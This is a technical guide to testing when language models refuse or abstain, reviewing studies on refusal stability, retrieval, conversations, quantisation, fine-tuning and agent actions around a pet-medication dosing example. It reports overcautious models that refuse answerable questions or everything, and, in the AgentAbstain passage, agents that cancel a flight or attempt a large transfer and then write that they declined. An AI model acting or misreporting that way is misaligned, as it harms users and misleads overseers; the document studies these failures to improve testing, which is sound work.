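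Whether a model should refuse for lack of knowledge depends on what it knows as well as on the request, so a threshold on the untrained model's confidence is a better baseline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* adjusts that threshold until the untrained model answers the same share of questions as the trained one, then compares their selective risks. Otherwise, the more cautious model could appear better only because it attempted fewer questions.

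The test should also include a program that always refuses. Under the scoring rule with confidence threshold t, this program scores zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows that any other model's average score, when correct answers earn 1 − t and wrong ones lose t, is

coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

On the half-and-half test, the trained model from *Abstain-R1* scores about 0.01 at t = 0.5 and −0.13 at t = 0.75, so at the stricter setting it does worse than refusing everything. This scoring rule is harsh because it gives no credit for telling the user what is missing, but a service that needs t = 0.75 should not ignore the result. Moon also found that open models' decisions on short factual questions could score below always abstaining.

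Finally, the developer should run the same general-ability tests before and after training, covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and the refusal of harmful requests. Wen and colleagues cite work on CoCoNot in which full fine-tuning made models refuse too much and forget general abilities, while LoRA reduced both problems. The tests should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that starts refusing questions it can still answer will lose accuracy on a knowledge test, as will one that has forgotten the facts. Asking each model for its best guess on the questions it refused can distinguish these cases. A model that only refuses too often may just need a different refusal threshold.

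## Testing stability across wordings, samples, conversations and model changes

The rates in an outcome table usually come from one reply to each request, under one prompt, from one copy of the model. A dosing service in use will receive the same question in many wordings, sample a new reply each time and perhaps run a compressed copy of the model. A stability test changes one of these conditions at a time and keeps the subject of the request the same. It should include some changes that ought to alter the model's decision, such as adding the dog's weight to a dosing question, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly stable.

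### Repeated samples

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 replies per request from each model, five at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

That range depends heavily on the number of samples, so it doesn't show the share of requests on which a model's decision is close. If a model's replies to every request had the same label 99% of the time, 20 samples would still include at least one different label for about 18% of requests (1 − 0.99²⁰). Larsen also found that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed on 6.7% to 12.0% of requests, which is a better estimate of how many decisions are close.

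The judge caused some of the changes. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text five times for 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one request in 643. The three-way labels added more variation. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance cut the share to 17.8%. A developer can avoid part of this problem by running the judge at temperature zero and giving identical replies a single label.

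For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a small sample of replies gives the same verdict as the majority of all replies. When the temperatures were pooled, a single reply matched the majority of 20 for 92.5% of requests. The table shows the results at each temperature, where the majority is taken from five replies.

| Temperature | Requests with mixed labels | One reply matches the majority | Majority of three matches |
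|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The matching figures somewhat overstate consistency, because each reply also counts towards the majority it is compared with. If a model refused a request half the time, one reply would match the majority of five 69% of the time. Even so, the table supports using one reply per request at temperature zero and several at higher temperatures. Output can still vary at temperature zero. Llama gave the same text all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. This variation probably occurs because graphics cards round sums slightly differently when they process requests in batches.

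Small failure rates add up when many people use a model. Suppose the trained model asks for the weight in 98% of its replies to one dosing message and invents a dose in the other 2%. If 50 owners send that message and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one invented dose is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

An average pass rate of 98% over a hundred different messages could also mean that two of them always produce a dose and the others never do. The developer can then find those two and add similar messages to the training data. If every message has a 2% failure rate instead, the developer can't single out any messages to fix, and an owner who keeps regenerating the reply can eventually get a dose. Only sampling each message repeatedly distinguishes these cases. Ten samples may not be enough, since a message with a 26% failure rate will pass all ten about one time in 20. At a 2%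 failure rate, the developer needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Larsen tested harmful requests, and refusals of ambiguous ones may be less consistent. Among the requests to Llama, those for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, as 89% of the 112 had fewer than 16 matching labels, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that instability occurs mostly where it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If so, a request with two plausible readings is likely to be unstable too.

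The closest comparison for abstention is *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), in which Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models solvable true-or-false logic problems with "Unknown" as a third option. When a model chose "Unknown", they ran the problem three more times. The model chose it again on all three runs for 66.1% of these problems, compared with the 8.2% expected if every reply were an independent draw at the model's average abstention rate. The problem therefore largely determined whether the model abstained. For the remaining third, a single test would have recorded an abstention that the model did not repeat on every rerun.

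Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average abstention rate by at most 7.4 points. Individual decisions may still be unstable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Wording, format and language

To test stability across wordings, a developer writes several versions of a request that call for the same decision. "How much prednisone should I give my beagle?" and "pred dose for a beagle pls" both leave out the dog's weight. Someone other than the writer should label each version, because a small edit can add or remove a possible meaning.

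An average over different wordings can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model makes the right decision in 80% of its replies across five wordings of each request. It may get 80% of the requests right in all five wordings, or it may fail on one wording of every request and so get none right in all five.

The answer options in the prompt also affect the results. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, adding "Unknown" as an option on the true-or-false problems lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice questions. Moving "Unknown" to a different position changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Replacing it with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" also had little effect, and the models kept choosing the extra option. In the Gemma 4 family, the smaller instruction-tuned models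 chose "Unknown" more often than the larger ones.

Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate abstention and are not expressing real uncertainty, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. When they removed the third option from problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would get 50%, so a model could score 66% by solving a third of the problems and guessing the rest. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, abstaining on problems with a 66% chance of success is the correct decision. One model also explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that it had inferred what the third option was for.

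The accuracy loss still matters in practice, particularly for a developer who has added a "needs information" option to an output schema, because the option may lead the model to abstain on requests it could have answered. The developer should measure false refusals on the same set of clear requests with and without the option.

Translating test requests into another language can change which ones the model should refuse. An English question about "my cousin" may be ambiguous because it doesn't say whether the cousin is a man or a woman. A French translator has to choose between *cousin* and *cousine*, which removes the ambiguity. Native speakers should therefore label the translated requests from scratch. If the model then refuses fewer of the requests that are still ambiguous than it did in the original language, the change of language is the likely cause.

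### Edits that remove the answer

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built the *RefusalBench* test by editing questions that models could already answer from supplied text. They wrote 176 kinds of edit, in six categories and at three strengths. In one example, the original question is when the East India Company took control of India. The edit changes the name to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the text, so the question could refer to either company.

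Low-strength edits introduce a doubt that a careful reader can resolve, so the model should still answer. Medium-strength edits make the question unanswerable, and high-strength edits make it obviously unanswerable. Including the low-strength edits shows which models refuse at the slightest irregularity. GPT-4o, for example, missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals on questions with a single supporting passage, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

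Each model was prompted to either answer or give a code for its reason for refusing. The table shows the results for the unanswerable single-passage questions, averaged over the models.

| What the edit introduced | Answered anyway | Refused for the right reason | Refused for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 31.4% | 18.4% |
| Contradiction in the text | 12.3% | 82.7% | 5.0% |
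| Missing information | 11.5% | 88.1% | 0.4% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Opinion or prediction asked of a factual text | 9.5% | 49.5% | 41.0% |

The models answered half of the ambiguous questions and about one in nine of the questions with missing information. This supports testing the two types separately.

The low score for level of detail is less worrying. A typical question asks for a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries. Models usually replied that information was missing, which is sensible even though the test counts it as wrong. "Missing information" was their default reason across the test, given in a quarter of all responses, so the 88.1% in that row is partly a result of how often they gave it.

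A second version of the test supplied ten passages with each question, some relevant and some not. The models answered 56.9% of the questions with missing information, up from 11.5%. They also refused 45.9% of the questions they should have answered, up from 34.3%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, refused for the right reason on only 47.4% of the unanswerable questions. A developer whose service retrieves ten passages per question should test with ten, because results with one may greatly overstate the model's performance.

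In *RefusalBench*, performance improved with scale for some models but not others, although the abstract claims that scale does not improve it. For Qwen 1.5, the share of unanswerable questions refused for the right reason stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, that share rose from 5.1% at 1 billion to 19.3% at 32 billion, and for Llama 3.1 it roughly tripled between 8 and 70 billion. Because the test requires an exact code, some of the smaller models' failures may also be failures to follow the format.

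Muhamed and colleagues also compared OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning alone with versions that had gone through preference optimisation too. Their chart shows that refusals improved by 11.6 points at 7 billion parameters and by under three points at 13 and 32 billion, but worsened by four points at 1 billion, though they describe the improvement as consistent. The result at 7 billion is encouraging, but the other results are a reason not to expect the same improvement at every size.

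A developer can use the same method to make new tests for a particular service, but the edits need checking because the models that wrote them judged quality poorly. *RefusalBench* kept an edit only if four models all approved it, and an expert who reviewed a sample still rejected about 7% of the single-passage questions and 12% of the ten-passage ones. Each round of testing also benefits from a fresh set of questions. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has adapted to them.

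### Helpful and irrelevant documents

Retrieval can change whether a model refuses a question even when the question stays the same. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used several methods to train Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse and tested it with different sets of documents. They first sampled the original model's answers to short factual questions without documents. They counted the questions it usually got right, about half of them, as ones it should answer.

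The comparison includes R-Tuning, here with "I don't know" as the target for questions whose answers the model didn't know, and in-context tuning, which places documents in the training examples. One version of in-context tuning used only irrelevant documents. Its target was the answer if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. Another version added examples with a helpful document among irrelevant ones, where the target was always the answer.

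The table gives false refusals followed by correct refusals for the first two conditions. In the last column, a document contains the answer, so nearly every refusal is a mistake. The correct refusal rates come from the paper's published refusal rates and precision, because its "recall" also counts wrong answers to answerable questions.

| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One helpful and nine irrelevant: all refusals |
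|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 7% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents only | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 23% |
| In-context, with helpful documents added | 0% / 3% | 2% / 10% | 0% |

When given ten irrelevant documents, the original model refused questions it could answer and questions it couldn't at almost the same rate. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates. With the documents present, the trained model refused 68% of the questions it could have answered without them, so a developer who tested it only without retrieval would have badly underestimated its false refusals.

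Training with irrelevant documents gave the best separation between correct refusals (58%) and false ones (27%). But the model had apparently learned to treat documents in general as unreliable, because it also refused 23% of questions when the documents contained the answer. Adding helpful documents to the training fixed this but also eliminated most of the correct refusals. The target in those added examples was always an answer, so the training mix may have contained too few refusals.

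Zhou and colleagues also tried using separate software to decide whether to answer or refuse. It compares how consistent the model's sampled answers are with and without the documents. It uses the answer given without documents if that answer seems reliable, and allows a refusal only if neither source looks reliable. With the model trained with irrelevant documents, this method produced 17.6% false refusals when all ten documents were irrelevant, compared with 46.2% for a single confidence threshold. Overall accuracy, which counts correct refusals as successes, rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The method requires sampling many answers to each question.

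A test of a retrieval service therefore needs to repeat the same questions under at least three conditions: with no documents, with only irrelevant documents, and with a helpful document among irrelevant ones. The irrelevant documents should be close to the subject, because real search engines rarely return completely unrelated text. For the dosing service, the irrelevant documents might be a page about prednisone for cats and another dog's record.

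### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's input also includes its own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. If the model asks for the dog's weight, the owner may say "I don't know, just give me a number." This adds no information, so the model should still abstain. If a model has an independent 95% chance of abstaining after each such push, it has an 86% chance of abstaining through three pushes and a 77% chance through five.

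Insistence does not always make models refuse less. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a claim, followed by evidence, and varied how the claim was stated. When a user insisted on the claim and the evidence was neutral, abstention rose by 41.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and by 21.1 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. However, the insisting user asked the model to confirm the claim, and replying that it could not do so counted as an abstention, so the request for confirmation may explain much of the rise. Asking for confirmation is also a different kind of pressure from demanding an answer that the model has already declined to give.

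A confident statement in an earlier assistant turn had the opposite effect. With neutral evidence, it lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points and gpt-oss's by 6.7. Nvidia's Nemotron almost never abstained under any condition. The result for Gemma suggests that one invented answer may make later ones more likely, because it stays in the conversation. If so, failures over several turns are not independent, and the calculation above would underestimate the risk of further failures after the first.

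A conversation test for the dosing service could include four versions of each request:

1. The owner insists three times without adding anything. The model should continue to abstain.
2. The owner supplies the weight after the model asks for it. The model should now answer.
3. The owner gives the prescription in one message, the number 22 in another and the unit in a third, with small talk in between. The model should answer only once it has all three.
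4. The conversation already contains a confident dose from the assistant, although nobody has given the weight. The model should withdraw the dose and ask.

The second version checks whether the model keeps refusing after its first refusal. For the third, the developer should also send the same facts in a single message. If the model answers correctly only when the facts arrive together, splitting them across messages is causing the failure.

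### Compressed models

Quantisation reduces a model's memory use by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values within a group of weights. If the weights in a group range from −0.08 to 0.08, the available values are about 0.011 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.005. Refusal training may have changed many weights by less than that. Rounding errors partly cancel out across thousands of weights, so most behaviour stays the same, but a close decision between answering and abstaining could change.

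*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested five quantised versions of each of ten models with 135 million to 12 billion parameters. The questions are about people described in a short text. For example, a man and a woman attend an engineering event, and the question is which of them is the engineer. If the text doesn't settle it, the correct choice is "Unknown".

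Quantisation changed abstention in both directions. An 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, chose "Unknown" more often, both wrongly (up 16 percentage points, as a share of all questions) and correctly (up 11.3 points). Accuracy, which counts both correct answers and correct uses of "Unknown", fell by only 0.4 points, so correct answers to clear questions must have fallen by nearly 12 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no change. The 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B instead abstained less on clear questions.

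The result also depended on the prompt. Paxton and colleagues repeated the test with five wordings of the instructions. The rate of wrong abstentions moved in the same direction under all five for only 13 of the 50 quantised versions. For SmolLM2's 8-bit version, the increase ranged from 4 to 32 points. These models had not been specially trained to abstain, and trained refusals could be more or less robust. The developer should therefore run the final tests on the exact file that the service will use.

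A model made by merging two fine-tuned models needs the same check. If both started from the same weights and only one was trained to refuse, averaging them halves the change that refusal training made to each weight. The effect of that training on behaviour could shrink to much less than half, or stay well above half.

### Later fine-tuning

A developer may train a model to refuse and later fine-tune it on new material, such as a clinic's past questions and answers. If every new example contains an answer, the fine-tuning rewards answering. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct became much less willing to admit ignorance after fine-tuning on ordinary question-answering data.

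Shi and colleagues trained linear probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The same probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model could still detect the difference but had stopped expressing it. As further evidence, they report that about 60 steps of refusal training largely restored its honesty score.

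The detailed results make this recovery look less impressive. One test mixes questions about real things with questions about things that don't exist. Renewed refusal training raised the F1 score on this test from 35.5 to 68.3, but the gap between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 13.8 points to 8.9. If half the questions are unanswerable, these figures imply the following refusal rates.

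| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct refusal rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 24% | 10% |
| After renewed refusal training | 98% | 89% |
| After restoring selected neurons | 82% | 46% |

Renewed refusal training had mostly taught the model to refuse everything. The table's last row shows a method proposed by Shi and colleagues, which uses a small set of examples to find neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but little for the new task. It restores the original values of the neurons that fine-tuning changed most, then adjusts them to fit the rest of the network. The repaired model was much better at separating questions it should refuse from those it should answer, and it kept nearly all its accuracy on the new task (30.3%, compared with 30.65% before the repair and 27.05% after renewed refusal training). However, it still refused nearly half of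 the questions about real things.

Preventing damage from later training is probably easier than repairing it. The developer can include refusals and similar answerable requests in any later training data, or do the refusal training last. Either way, the developer needs to measure the two refusal rates again.

### A test plan

The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so it makes sense to test a moderate number of requests broadly and then look more closely at the failures. For each request, the variance of the measured rate is roughly

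V/W + p(1 − p)/(WS),

where W is the number of wordings, S is the number of samples per wording, V is the variance between wordings and p is the average rate. Suppose that p is 0.8 and that rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Five wordings with five samples each give an uncertainty of about 12 points for one request. Doubling the samples lowers this to 10.6, while doubling the wordings lowers it to 8.5. Extra wordings are therefore the better use of computing time, although people have to write and check them.

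A reasonable plan for a small model might be:

1. Choose 100 pairs of requests from the service's own subject, each with one version the model should answer and one it shouldn't. Include ambiguous requests as well as unanswerable ones.
2. Write five wordings of each and sample five replies to each wording, using the service's own prompt, temperature and model file. This produces 5,000 replies.
3. Repeat with one wording and three samples under each document condition that the service will meet.
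4. Run the four conversation versions three times each on 50 of the pairs, with up to three pushes.
5. Take 150 samples of any request for which a wrong answer would be serious, even if it passed every earlier test.
6. After quantising, merging or further training, repeat step 2 and compare the results request by request.

Generating the replies takes little time. Kirichenko and colleagues provide a reduced version of AbstentionBench with 100 questions per dataset, which Llama 3.1 8B can complete in less than five minutes on one older graphics card. For most kinds of question, recall on the reduced version was within 5% of recall on the full benchmark. Checking the wordings and the judge's labels will take far longer.

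The report should give the correct and false refusal rates for each condition, the worst wording, and the share of requests on which every reply was right. It should list each request that failed and how often it did, and state the temperature, the number of samples and the prompt. Margins of error should treat each pair of requests as one unit, because 25 replies to one request are not 25 independent tests. This is easy to do by resampling whole pairs many times and measuring how much the rates vary.

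## Testing whether refusal carries over to new subjects, questions and actions

A model that asks for the dog's weight however the request is worded may have learned to notice when a necessary fact is missing. Or it may have learned something much narrower, such as asking a question whenever a message mentions prednisone and contains no number. Stability tests can't show which it has learned, because they don't change the subject of the request.

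A developer can test whether refusal carries over by changing the subject, the kind of problem or the activity. A tax question that omits the year changes the subject, but the problem is still a missing fact. A dosing message that gives the weight as "22", with no unit, changes the kind of problem, because the weight is ambiguous rather than missing. An instruction to order the tablets changes the activity, because the model could place a wrong order before it replies to the owner.

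### From questions about time to other questions

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of over 20,000 questions whose answers depend on a date. Each question comes with a long text, and some of the questions have no answer. One of these asks who was married to Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had no husband. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968 to 1974.

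They then tested the models on subjects that have little to do with time. One test used 3,000 questions from SQuAD v2, about half of which could not be answered from the passage supplied. The others were MMLU and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They removed the correct option from 12% of these questions and a wrong option from the rest, so that every question had three options. To abstain correctly, a model had to recognise that all three were wrong.

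A change in refusal rates can have two causes. The model may have become readier to refuse, or better at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish them. It assumes that a model refuses when some internal score passes a threshold, and that the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

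d′ = z(correct refusal rate) − z(false refusal rate),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model refuses at random. At a d′ of 1, a model that catches 69% of the unanswerable questions will also refuse 31% of the answerable ones.

The table applies this to the published counts for supervised fine-tuning on the easier version of TimeQA. Each pair of percentages gives the correct refusal rate, then the false refusal rate. The false refusal rates for MMLU and HellaSwag assume 1,760 answerable questions in each, based on the 12% share.

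| Model and test | Before training | After training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SQuAD v2 | 83% / 71% | 69% / 45% | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| 1.5B, MMLU | 8% / 6% | 12% / 8% | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| 1.5B, HellaSwag | 15% / 15% | 18% / 9% | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| 7B, SQuAD v2 | 13% / 1% | 69% / 22% | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| 7B, MMLU | 7% / 3% | 17% / 5% | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| 7B, HellaSwag | 3% / 3% | 14% / 8% | 0.1 → 0.3 |

On SQuAD, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct refusals rose from 13% to 69%, but its false refusals also rose, from 1% to 22%. Its d′ hardly changed, so training had mostly made it more likely to refuse any question. The smaller model's correct refusals fell on the same test, although the paper's text describes a consistent improvement. Its false refusals fell even further, so it became slightly better at distinguishing questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

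The value of d′ rose in all six comparisons, but by no more than 0.4. Training therefore made the models slightly better at judging when to refuse on the new tests, while greatly changing their overall tendency to refuse. Training on the harder version of TimeQA worked less well, and the smaller model's correct refusals fell on all three tests after it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning made models overconfident. On TimeQA itself, it reduced both false and correct refusals. The SQuAD results suggest that whether training raises or lowers a model's refusal rate depends on how often the model refused before. The small model's refusal rate across all the SQuAD questions fell from 77% to 57%, while the larger model's rose from 7% to 46%. These supervised runs are a weak basis for judging the method, however, because after training the small model's output exactly matched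 the expected one on only 1.8% of the easier TimeQA questions, down from 8.1%.

### Reinforcement learning on the same questions

Reinforcement learning worked much better on TimeQA but much worse elsewhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained first on worked examples written by OpenAI's o1, then with GRPO. On TimeQA's easier questions, it correctly refused 38% of those without an answer and wrongly refused 9% of the rest, for a d′ of about 1.0. On SQuAD, it correctly refused 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions, compared with 1,266 before either stage of training. It correctly refused 8 of 240 on MMLU and 5 of 240 on HellaSwag.

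The model still seems able to read a passage. Given a text about steam engines, it correctly found the year by which 10,000-horsepower engines had become feasible. But when asked which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy, it answered "Netherlands", although the passage said that the Netherlands often uses it.

The reward probably explains much of this. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, a correct refusal earned 1, and a false refusal or an answer to an unanswerable question earned 0. As with *Abstain-R1*'s reward, whether refusing earns more than answering depends on how likely the question is to be unanswerable. Based on the published scores, answering an answerable question earned about 1 point on average by the end of training, so refusing earned more only when a question was more likely than not to be unanswerable. Only one in eight training questions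 was unanswerable. On an unfamiliar test, where a model can barely tell which questions are unanswerable, this reward favours answering nearly everything.

Raising the share of unanswerable training questions to 50% made the model refuse all 2,866 questions in the TimeQA test. At that share, refusing every question gave an average reward of 0.5. Answering every question would have given about the same reward at the accuracy the model reached in the first run, and less at its accuracy at the start of training. This is close to the condition that Che and colleagues identified for abstention collapse.

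### From research papers to Wikipedia

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *GRACE*. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer from retrieved passages. If the passages contain the answer, the model must quote the evidence before answering. Otherwise, it must mark the evidence as insufficient and may then guess from memory. Many specifications would treat a marked guess as only a partial abstention.

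They trained one version on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and another on HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia. They report that the QASPER version scored about 2 percentage points lower in overall accuracy than the HotpotQA version when both were tested on HotpotQA, and the four published comparisons average 2.6 points. The test set can be identified as HotpotQA from the number of questions.

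This is a small loss, but training on HotpotQA itself had produced little gain. The table gives balanced accuracy on HotpotQA. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of answerable questions answered correctly and the share of unanswerable questions marked unanswerable.

| How the passages were found | Untrained, three examples in prompt | Trained on QASPER | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
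| Search by meaning | 75.2% | 75.1% | 78.9% |
| Keyword search | 74.7% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Search by meaning, then reranking | 75.0% | 72.4% | 77.0% |

A better measure of transfer is the share of the available gain that carries over:

(transferred score − baseline) / (directly trained score − baseline).

With search by meaning, the share of the gain that carried over was (75.1 − 75.2)/(78.9 − 75.2), or roughly zero. Putting three HotpotQA examples in the prompt worked about as well as training on 2,593 questions about research papers. With keyword search, about a fifth of the gain carried over, and with reranking the transferred model did worse than the prompted one. These differences are uncertain because they come from single training runs, and the reranking test had only 87 unanswerable questions. The reverse test, from HotpotQA to QASPER, would have been more informative, because training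 on QASPER raised balanced accuracy there from 60.5% to 74.6%.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show that the loss was mostly on unanswerable questions. With search by meaning, the model trained on QASPER answered 90.9% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly, almost the same as the 91.6% for the model trained on HotpotQA. But it recognised only 59.3% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 66.2%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the transferred model marked evidence as insufficient when it was sufficient. If the model made that mistake and then guessed correctly, the answer may have counted as a success.

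The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. GRACE changed the subject but kept the prompt, the output format and the reason for abstaining, which was always a missing passage. Going from TimeQA to MMLU changed all four. GRACE also trained on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and gave the model a point for correctly choosing whether to answer, so its reward favoured answering less strongly than the other study's did.

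Other results show refusal carrying over too broadly, to questions the model should have answered. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with TrustAlign, an earlier method with its own training data. The resulting model recognised 97% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but answered only 11% of the answerable ones correctly. RSRR's false refusals on StrategyQA fit the same pattern, as do the "don't know" tokens that R-Tuning frequently attached to correct answers on new datasets.

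GRACE suggests that editing the training data can help a model transfer to unfamiliar search methods. Its training data came from several search methods, and for half the questions the researchers removed the supporting passage and replaced it with another. A model trained without this editing scored slightly higher than one trained with it when the test used a search method from training (79.7% compared with 78.9%), but lower when the search method was unfamiliar (76.2% compared with 79.0%). It had apparently learned something about the familiar search results that didn't apply elsewhere. A developer who tested only with a search method from training would therefore have chosen the version that transferred worse.

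### From missing facts to ambiguous wording

There is little direct evidence on whether training a model on questions with missing information helps it handle ambiguity. Arora and colleagues' training in mathematics could raise a model's average score on AbstentionBench, but that average covers several kinds of unanswerable question, so it doesn't show whether the model handles ambiguity better. *Abstain-R1*'s smaller gains on benchmarks outside its own test don't show this either, because its training data excluded ambiguous wording.

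Training a model to refuse when a question omits a weight will probably transfer only weakly to ambiguous questions. The model can't calculate an answer without the missing fact, but it can answer an ambiguous question by using the first reading it finds. Training on questions with missing weights never rewards it for considering a second reading when the first already gives an answer.

A developer could test this with matched pairs from the dosing service:

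1. Train one copy of the model on 1,000 pairs in which one request lacks a fact.
2. Train another copy on 1,000 pairs in which one request is ambiguous, with the same settings.
3. Give both copies, and the original model with a good prompt, the same new ambiguous and clear requests.
4. Calculate d′ for each model and the share of the available gain that carried over.

Suppose the prompted model has a d′, which measures how well it separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer, of 0.5 on ambiguous requests. The copy trained on missing facts scores 0.8 and the copy trained on ambiguity scores 2.0. Training on missing facts then gives 0.3/1.5, or 20%, of the improvement from training on ambiguity, and the developer should add ambiguous examples to the training data. If the copy trained on missing facts merely refuses more of everything, it will make more correct refusals without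 raising its d′.

The test should score what the model says as well as whether it abstains. A model trained on missing facts might respond to "She weighs 22" by asking for the dog's weight, which the owner has already given. The test should count this reply as a failure to identify the problem.

### From answers to actions

An agent, a model that operates other software, can do harm directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing value in the instruction or a tool that fails, so that the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. The main score counts a pair only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random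 with probability p scores p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 25%.

Of the 17 large commercial and open models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained from 59.1% of those they should have refused. Ambiguous instructions were harder for these agents too, with an average score of 39%, compared with 51% for instructions that lacked a necessary value.

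In 2.6% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then wrote that it had declined or needed clarification. A judge that read only the reply would have accepted many of these. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The traveller would have lost the old booking without getting a new one. Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars when they should have abstained, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

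Some problems became visible only while the agent was working, for instance when two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent continued even though a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped it.

Liu and colleagues tested no small models and no models with special refusal training, so their results don't measure how well a trained refusal carries over to actions. They do show why refusing correctly in conversation is poor evidence that a model will also refuse to act. Most refusal training scores the final reply. A model could learn to write a good request for the dog's weight and still place the order before asking, because no training example penalised the order.

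*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides data for training a model to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that the available tools can't meet the request. Preference optimisation on this data improved the model's choices considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning did. For a service that places orders, training on such choices is safer than relying on refusals learned from questions and answers.

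The developer should also test the orders the model places. Each test pair could contain one complete prescription and one that omits the dog's weight. The software should record every command the model sends. The model fails if it orders tablets for the incomplete prescription, regardless of what it then writes to the owner.

### What the model's activations suggest

If different kinds of refusal share an internal mechanism, training on one kind should affect the others. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared mechanism in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They wrote 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request asks about something fictional or impossible to verify, one is harmful, and the other two are acceptable counterparts of the first two. For example, the four requests might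 ask how to find the phone number of a fictional person, a real private person and two harmless targets.

The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it began to reply. They subtracted the activations for each acceptable request from those for its counterpart, then averaged the differences to get one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, far above the 0.02 or so typical of unrelated directions.

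A linear probe trained to separate harmful requests from acceptable ones also separated unanswerable requests from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on unanswerable requests reached only 58% to 63% on harmful ones, where guessing would get 50%. Refusals of harmful requests and refusals of unanswerable ones differed most clearly in the final layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later.

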